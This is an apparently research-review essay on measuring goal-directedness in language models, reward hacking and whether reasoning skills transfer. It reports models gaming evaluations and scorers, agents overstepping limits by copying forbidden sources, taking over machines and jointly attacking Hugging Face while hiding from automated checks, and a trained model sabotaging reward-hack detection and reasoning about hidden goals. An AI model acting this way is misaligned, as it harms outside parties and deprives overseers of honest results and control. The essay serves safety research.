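Researchers can't tell from training rewards alone which goal a model has learned, so they have to test its behaviour or look inside the network. Some have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, and others have studied models that achieved high scores using methods their developers had ruled out.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure compares two predictions of each choice. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some degree of skill, and the other treats every option as equally likely:

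goal-directedness = average of [ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(1 / number of options)]

The calculation uses whichever degree of skill predicts the behaviour best.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction from the goal gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score, 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because reliable avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

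In experiments on a small grid, an agent's score fell towards zero as its moves became more random. A perfect player's score also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The measure depends heavily on what researchers choose to look at. A system that pursues something nobody thought to measure gets a misleadingly low score, and two goals that coincide under the test conditions can predict the behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to later work. They prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. A short test should therefore pick up signs of a long-term goal, but it may not show how far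 ahead the goal reaches.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask instead how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal in its prompt. This separates a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't try very hard:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measured abilities should allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, so its score is 1/2.

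The researchers tested eight models on tasks like this one. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings would cut the error to a quarter of that. Models took many readings when estimating a height was the whole task, but every model took significantly fewer when the estimate was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability.

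The models that came out best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept to the task in another test, using nearly all of their ability even though a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work. The models also ranked similarly from task to task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

These results provide little evidence about reasoning models. Everitt and colleagues tried some but left them out because the models often invented the environment's replies. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, so even a perfect score would not distinguish a model with no other goal from one doing the task as a means to another goal.

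A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), does change the conditions. Its agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult and with tasks that required intermediate goals, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also probed the agent's activations for information about the goal.

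*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical faults in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and related problems in attempts to locate goals inside a network. This is a good reason to distrust a single number for goal-directedness, but it matters less for a comparison, such as whether the same model stops or carries on when its score can no longer change.

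### Cheating on evaluations

Reward hacking provides evidence from much stronger models. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

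| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust, but the gap between the first and the last shows how often the model got a passing score without doing the task in the required way.

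AlphaEvolve also exploited faulty evaluators, but its outer program chose among thousands of candidates, so it was enough for one to exploit a fault by chance. In METR's evaluation, the model's network stayed fixed, and it had to find and exploit the fault during its own attempt. That looks more like steering toward an outcome, but it could also be a habit if training has rewarded models for looking for weaknesses in whatever task they are given.

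OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that training rewarded agents for using methods outside the task. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time. It delivered exactly what it was told to, so its goal stayed within the task even though its methods did not. OpenAI's review found that such behaviour became more common during training runs that contributed to the model behind the July 2026 incident.

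METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### When cheating spreads

Researchers at Anthropic found that cheating can spread far beyond the tests on which a model learns it, so it can be more than a problem of measurement. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheating.

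At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful goals in half of its answers. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

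The most surprising remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Preventing the cheating altogether also worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations.

The sabotage had earned no reward in training, which is evidence against the idea that what a model learns from a bounded reward stays within the task. But the rewarded outcomes alone don't explain the sabotage, because the model cheated just as successfully with permission as without it, and the permission changed only what the cheating meant. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who break rules in one way tend to break them in others. In that case, training would have given the model something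 more like a rule-breaker's character than a plan.

Inoculation may be a less complete remedy than the percentages suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour behind contextual triggers. If inoculation has this effect, a model could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in its situation resembles its training. The study that reported the percentages also began by teaching the model how to cheat, so they aren't estimates for ordinary training.

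### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case outside a designed experiment is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises and meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

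Many of the exercises were probably impossible to solve in the required way. The agents soon found another way to produce the correct answers, but believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how this scorer worked, so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. (An agent could have several motives.) The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30.

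OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since most agents had both motives. The counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, sorted the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer. They had read a description of the scoring, predicted that it would fail them because of how they had found the answer, and looked for ways to change the result. The attacks did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct answer however the agent had found it. The agents' behavior is some of the strongest evidence that reasoning models plan according to the outcomes they expect, since a fixed habit of probing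 wouldn't have depended on what the agents believed about the scorer.

One agent explicitly compared outcomes in its written reasoning. It had prepared an experiment from which the other agents would learn something about the scorer, but it judged that the chance of the experiment helping was smaller than the risk to its own task. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. The maze experiments showed that written reasoning can misrepresent what a network computes, but here the agent's action matched what it wrote.

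### A goal within the task or beyond it

One interpretation is that the agents' goal was limited to their task, though their methods were not. Each wanted to pass its exercise, in the behavioural sense of "wanted", and breaking into a company was a step towards that. The other is that they also had goals that outlast the task, such as gaining access and capabilities in general, which the exercise gave them an opportunity to pursue.

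Much of the evidence fits the first reading. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. If the agents had wanted access for its own sake, those with solvable exercises should have had nearly as much reason to join in. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in the attack when it proved unrelated to the programs in the exercises. The agents also tried mostly to hide their actions from automated checks, and made only rare and weak attempts to hide them from people.

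The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain this way. Some ran risky experiments that could ruin their own chances, and some arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended. One wrote that it would never see the result but that helping was altruistic. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and worked on whatever might help the group.

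These agents were pursuing results beyond their own scores, which the simplest form of the first reading doesn't predict. But many of them thought they had already failed, so they gave up little. Others gave in to pressure, and OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks. An agent that adopts a goal from messages it reads has a goal wider than its task, but it may lose that goal when the run ends and the messages are gone. The second reading is most worrying if the network itself carries the goal into every new run, but nothing in the two reports establishes that it does.

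The agents rarely limited the means they used. In one case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request some data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and carried on. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did.

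In July, the effect on people outside the evaluation was the same under either reading. Tallinn had asked in 2011 what would stop a system from doing damage while it worked on a hard question, and trying to pass the test was enough to lead these agents to do damage. But the readings predict different behavior in other situations. If the first is right, developers can do a great deal to prevent such damage by removing impossible tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to give up. If the second is right, the same model may look for similar opportunities while doing easy work.

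### Observations that would separate the readings

The most direct test is to finalize an agent's score, make sure the agent knows it is final, and leave it running with its tools. An agent whose goal ends with the task should stop or do nothing in particular, while one with a further goal has no reason to stop. The agents that carried on for days after finding the right answer don't provide this test, because they believed their scores were still in doubt. The agents that sent information to others after submitting come closer, but they had already been exchanging messages with them for hours or days.

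A related test would give an agent a solvable task and let it choose between a better score and a lasting advantage, such as access that later runs could use. Everitt and colleagues' measure could then show whether the agent held back effort on the task. The agents that sacrificed their chances in July made a similar choice, but most of them had little chance left to give up.

Researchers could also give one model many unrelated tasks and see whether it keeps pursuing the same side aim. MacDiarmid and colleagues did something similar with a model trained to cheat at programming, testing it for sabotage and asking about its goals. The model misbehaved across settings, but this doesn't show that a single aim was behind the misbehaviour.

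OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the July exercises, and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Christiano argued that a goal users can change through the prompt isn't the dangerous kind, and this result supports applying his argument here. But a model that behaved well only in settings that looked like customer use would produce the same drop. That possibility is hard to dismiss because METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about METR's evaluation environment.

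Wijk and colleagues did not try to settle the question. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They could read what the research model had written but could not give it new tasks. OpenAI has since shut down the model, which led the attack, and moved its weights to restricted storage, so outsiders can't test it on new tasks.

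## Whether skill on checkable problems carries over to the open world

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real damage, but breaking into a computer resembles the tasks that developers train on, because a command usually works or fails within seconds. The critics of tool AI worried more about plans to cure a disease or make somebody rich. Nobody can easily check such a plan in advance, its results may take months, and other people react while it is being carried out. A system that carries it out has to predict the effects of its actions, change course when something unexpected happens, and judge without a verifier whether the work is going well. Theorem provers can mostly avoid these difficulties, which is partly why Yudkowsky considered them less dangerous than scientists.

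If practice on mathematics also produces the ability to plan in the open world, a company could create a capable planner by training it only on harmless problems. Developers have more control over what their models can do if they have to train each ability directly.

### Two early predictions

In *The Problem with Reasoners* (November 2024), the researcher Aidan McLaughlin argued that models like o1 "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". Reinforcement learning works best when rewards are clear and frequent, as they are in mathematics and programming but not in most other work. A program could learn to write philosophy essays using a teacher's grades as the reward, he reasoned, but then it would never surpass the teacher.

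His evidence came from the earliest reasoning models. o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing, although it cost six times as much. The smaller o1-mini only matched GPT-3.5 on a test of emotional understanding. When an early version of R1 was asked to write a haiku, it reasoned much like an ordinary model told to think step by step, without the style it used for mathematics.

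McLaughlin predicted that if companies built better reasoning models but not larger ones, AI would stay at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, philosophy, understanding social trends and commenting on essays. This prediction is hard to grade, because companies have also changed much else about their models, including the tasks they train on. He also suspected that a model trained to think for a million tokens might end up able to do only mathematics. So far this looks wrong. The longest reasoning he had seen from o1 was about 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged more than ten times that in Huang's trials, and it is still a general-purpose product.

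An early reply, *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughin*, objected that the training method doesn't need an exact check, only a judge slightly better than the model's own guesses. Suppose a model writes two versions of an essay and a judge picks the better one 55 per cent of the time. Of every 100 comparisons, 55 push the model towards better essays and 45 towards worse ones, a net gain of 10, compared with 100 for a perfect verifier. Training with the weak judge is slower but still improves the model if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge consistently favours confident essays, the model learns to sound confident.

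An essay that Epoch AI published in 2025 made more definite predictions. It predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman at "pure reasoning tasks", where answers are easy to check and there is plenty of relevant text to learn from beforehand. It gave a chance of about 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would beat any top mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements, with 30 days for each statement. It predicted that reliable agents for ordinary computer work would come significantly later. Video editing was one example, because instructions for the software are easy to find, but the judgement of what looks right isn't written down in a usable form and feedback on each edit is hard to get.

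The mathematical prediction looks plausible after the olympiad results and the Erdős proofs, though a few celebrated proofs are weak evidence about arbitrary statements. Agents have advanced quickly too, and METR estimates that they can now complete tasks that take people many hours. But they have done best at programming and computer security, where programs can check much of the work, as we would expect from the essay's argument.

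### From mathematics to other checkable tasks

Researchers can test transfer by training a model on mathematics alone and then giving it something else to do. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model without any training for conversation. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another copy learned by imitation, from correct solutions that a larger model had written. The scores are percentages:

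| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The planning result stands out because ACPBench questions are about actions and what they change, but much of the gain may be an artefact. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on the same collection of mathematics problems and measured 54.3 per cent before reinforcement learning and 66.1 after, a gain of about 12 points. The two studies report nearly the same score for the trained model, so Huan and colleagues' 10.7 per cent for the untrained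 model probably reflects how they tested it.

The same training had a different effect on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its score on ACPBench fell from 69.3 to 65.0. On a tool-use test, Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7 while Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6. Both models improved on most of the mathematics tests, so gains in mathematics did not predict results on the other tests.

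Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution:

chance of success = sum over all strategies of (chance of choosing it × chance that it works)

In an invented example, a model has two strategies, calculating and looking for a relevant rule, and at first it chooses each half the time. Mathematics training makes it calculate 90 per cent of the time. On one new task calculating works 80 per cent of the time and rules work 20 per cent. On another, calculating works 10 per cent of the time and rules work 70 per cent. The model's success rates change as follows:

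first task: from 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

second task: from 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40 to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16

The model is as good at each strategy as it was before, but it now does better on one task and much worse on the other.

To see whether real models change in this way, the researchers had a language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 answers from before training compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 from after training used a faster search. The untrained model may still have been able to use the faster search occasionally.

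This fits the sceptics' view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use some of the methods it already had, but results are mixed when the model gets many attempts at each problem. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen solved 90.0 per cent of AIME 2024 problems at least once before training and 83.3 per cent after. On BoxNet, a puzzle it could rarely solve before training, the share rose from 34.0 to 51.0 per cent.

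### What imitation can carry over

If skill transferred after reinforcement learning but not after imitation, that would support the idea that rewarding outcomes produces general problem-solving. Two later studies weaken the evidence for this difference between the two training methods.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues when their model imitated each mathematical solution once. After eight passes through the solutions, the model scored higher than it had before training in programming, science and following instructions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, while imitation usually gets one solution. When they matched the number of samples, imitation carried over to other subjects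 about as well as reinforcement learning did, and slightly better when they also mixed solutions from two models.

Hou and colleagues found that larger collections included more of the rare problem-solving methods, and that models later used those methods on questions outside mathematics. But 90 per cent of the best mixture came from a model that had already been trained by reinforcement learning, so rewards had helped produce the methods, even though another model could then learn them by copying text.

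Mathematical content may not be necessary either. Ren and colleagues trained a model to imitate long attempts at Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent, and its programming score rose from 37.5 to 43.8 per cent. They suggest that the model improved because habits such as checking and backtracking carried over.

The training on long solutions also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A model would use phrases like "for educational purposes" as it reasoned towards an answer. The effect was much smaller when the researchers removed the chains of thought from the training solutions, so they attribute it to the reasoning habits rather than the mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that a model which has learned to keep looking for an answer treats its own objection as another obstacle to get past. The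 experiment didn't test that explanation, and these models had no safety training.

Yudkowsky illustrated these kinds of transfer with an example about red and blue cars. None of these experiments tests his bolder suggestion that skill at proving theorems also carries over to manipulating people.

### Rewards without an exact check

Developers can't simply apply R1-Zero's method to open-world tasks, because it needs too many scored attempts. A program could score each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers immediately. Testing 5.3 million business plans would take more than 1,300 years if each plan took three months to succeed or fail and a company could test 1,000 at a time.

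Developers have to score something available sooner than real-world results. They can use a simulated business, but its customers and competitors react only as the simulation allows. They can also use old cases with known results. These are good practice for forecasting, since a model's prediction can't change an event that has already happened, but they don't show what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Developers can also ask a person or another model to judge the work before there are any results.

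In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a verifier with a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. An automatic check scored one copy's answers to mathematics problems, and the reward model scored another copy's answers to chat requests.

The two copies improved about equally at mathematics. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 71.6 per cent, the copy trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 79.8, and the copy trained on chat scored 79.2. They differed more on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to a reference response. The untrained model scored 4.3 per cent, the mathematics copy scored 29.9, and the chat copy scored 61.2. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects scored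 only 30.3.

McLaughlin was therefore wrong about transfer in this case, since practice with a verifier did help with open-ended requests, though much less than direct training did. The AlpacaEval scores also depend on a language model's judgment of each response. A business plan can impress a judge and still fail, so training on such judgments teaches a model to write convincing responses, but not necessarily ones that work.

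### Practice in a simulated office

Long tasks with tools come closer to the work the critics had in mind. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and other office services. A program scored each attempt by checking the final state of the environment against a list of criteria, and could give partial credit.

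Their example of an office task is reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which to cancel. An agent can convert every contract to a monthly cost and lose track of one that renews next week, or cancel a cheap program that a more important one depends on. To avoid such mistakes, it has to anticipate the consequences of its choices and keep the purpose of the whole task in mind while it works on the details.

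The training included no programming, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code nearly doubled. Ritchie and colleagues compared individual attempts from before and after training and found that the trained model chose better intermediate goals, kept more reliably to the requirements of the overall task and checked its work more carefully.

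The researchers hypothesize that long tasks strengthen these habits in general, which resembles Soares's claim that a system able to complete long tasks must keep returning to its target. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies, so an independent replication would be useful. Even if they are right, the targets in both kinds of work came from the prompt, and a program could check the results.

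The benefits of training with tools don't always carry over so widely. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool solved 84 problems from a mathematics test, the same number as before training. It solved three new problems but failed three it had previously solved. Direct training on outcomes was useful on a different group of problems, where the agent solved nine that an agent trained by imitation on the same material could not, while the reverse happened only once.

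### When something unexpected happens

An agent in the open world also has to notice when its methods have stopped working. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up places and do calculations with tools until it succeeded almost every time. They then gave some of the tools random names. One tool kept its name, but its description now said that agents should not use it. Another multiplied a number by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and some returned an error message or nothing.

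To measure how quickly an agent changed course, the researchers counted n, the number of times it tried an option that no longer worked:

adaptation score = e^(−(n − 1))

An agent that switches after one failed attempt scores 1, one that switches after two scores 0.37, and one that switches after three scores 0.14.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents trained by imitation both did worse after the changes. Those trained by imitation relied too heavily on familiar names and sequences of steps. Those trained by reinforcement learning better understood what the tools were for, but had trouble recognizing when a task was impossible. Lv and colleagues call this problem "boundary blindness" and blame it on the reward.

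A reward could cause this if it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Giving up then always earns 0, while an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success earns 0.01 on average, so training never favours giving up. o1-preview gave full plans for impossible block-stacking problems, which fits this pattern, and many of the July exercises were probably impossible too. An agent with this habit can do harm without any goal beyond its task, because in the open world the right response to an obstacle is often to stop. Developers can reward an agent for recognizing impossible tasks, but only if they know which tasks are impossible.

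Recovering from mistakes seems hard to learn too. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 attempts by an agent before reinforcement learning with 100 after it. The trained agent was better at solving a task after a failed command and at checking what it had written, but recovery was still its weakest skill. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model trained only on puzzles could solve more hard mathematics problems than before when given many attempts. However, ordinary reinforcement learning made it calculate and check for longer but make fewer moves to recover from a failing approach. A bonus for novelty preserved some of those moves and improved the transfer to mathematics.

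### The missing combination

The transfer studies cover different parts of what the critics worried about, and none of them covers everything:

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Predicting consequences | Revising after surprises | Judging without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | mathematics | planning questions | yes, in set problems | no | no |
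| Yin and colleagues | mathematics or chat | open-ended requests | little | no | yes |
| Ritchie and colleagues | office tasks | software engineering | yes | yes | partly, since tests can check code |
| Lv and colleagues | simulated tools | altered tools | little | yes | no |

Most of these models are small, and the strongest models of 2026 cope with surprises much better. The July agents, for example, changed their methods when they expected the scorer to reject their answers. But OpenAI had trained these agents on tasks with tools, so their behavior is not evidence that skill carried over from mathematics. Companies rarely publish a full list of their training tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial model's skill carried over from other tasks or came from practice on similar ones.

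*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews three studies of agency from 2025, two of them by METR. It finds weak evidence of agency in narrow domains and concludes that it is uncertain whether this agency generalizes. None of the studies tested whether an agent that works independently on programming could also work independently on weapons engineering or on manipulating people.

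Researchers could test Yudkowsky's claim about theorems and people by training one copy of a model on mathematics and comparing it with a copy without that training. Both would take part in negotiations that last for weeks, and neither would have practised negotiating. Slow results are less of an obstacle here than in training, which may take millions of attempts, because a few hundred negotiations run at the same time would be enough to reveal a large difference.
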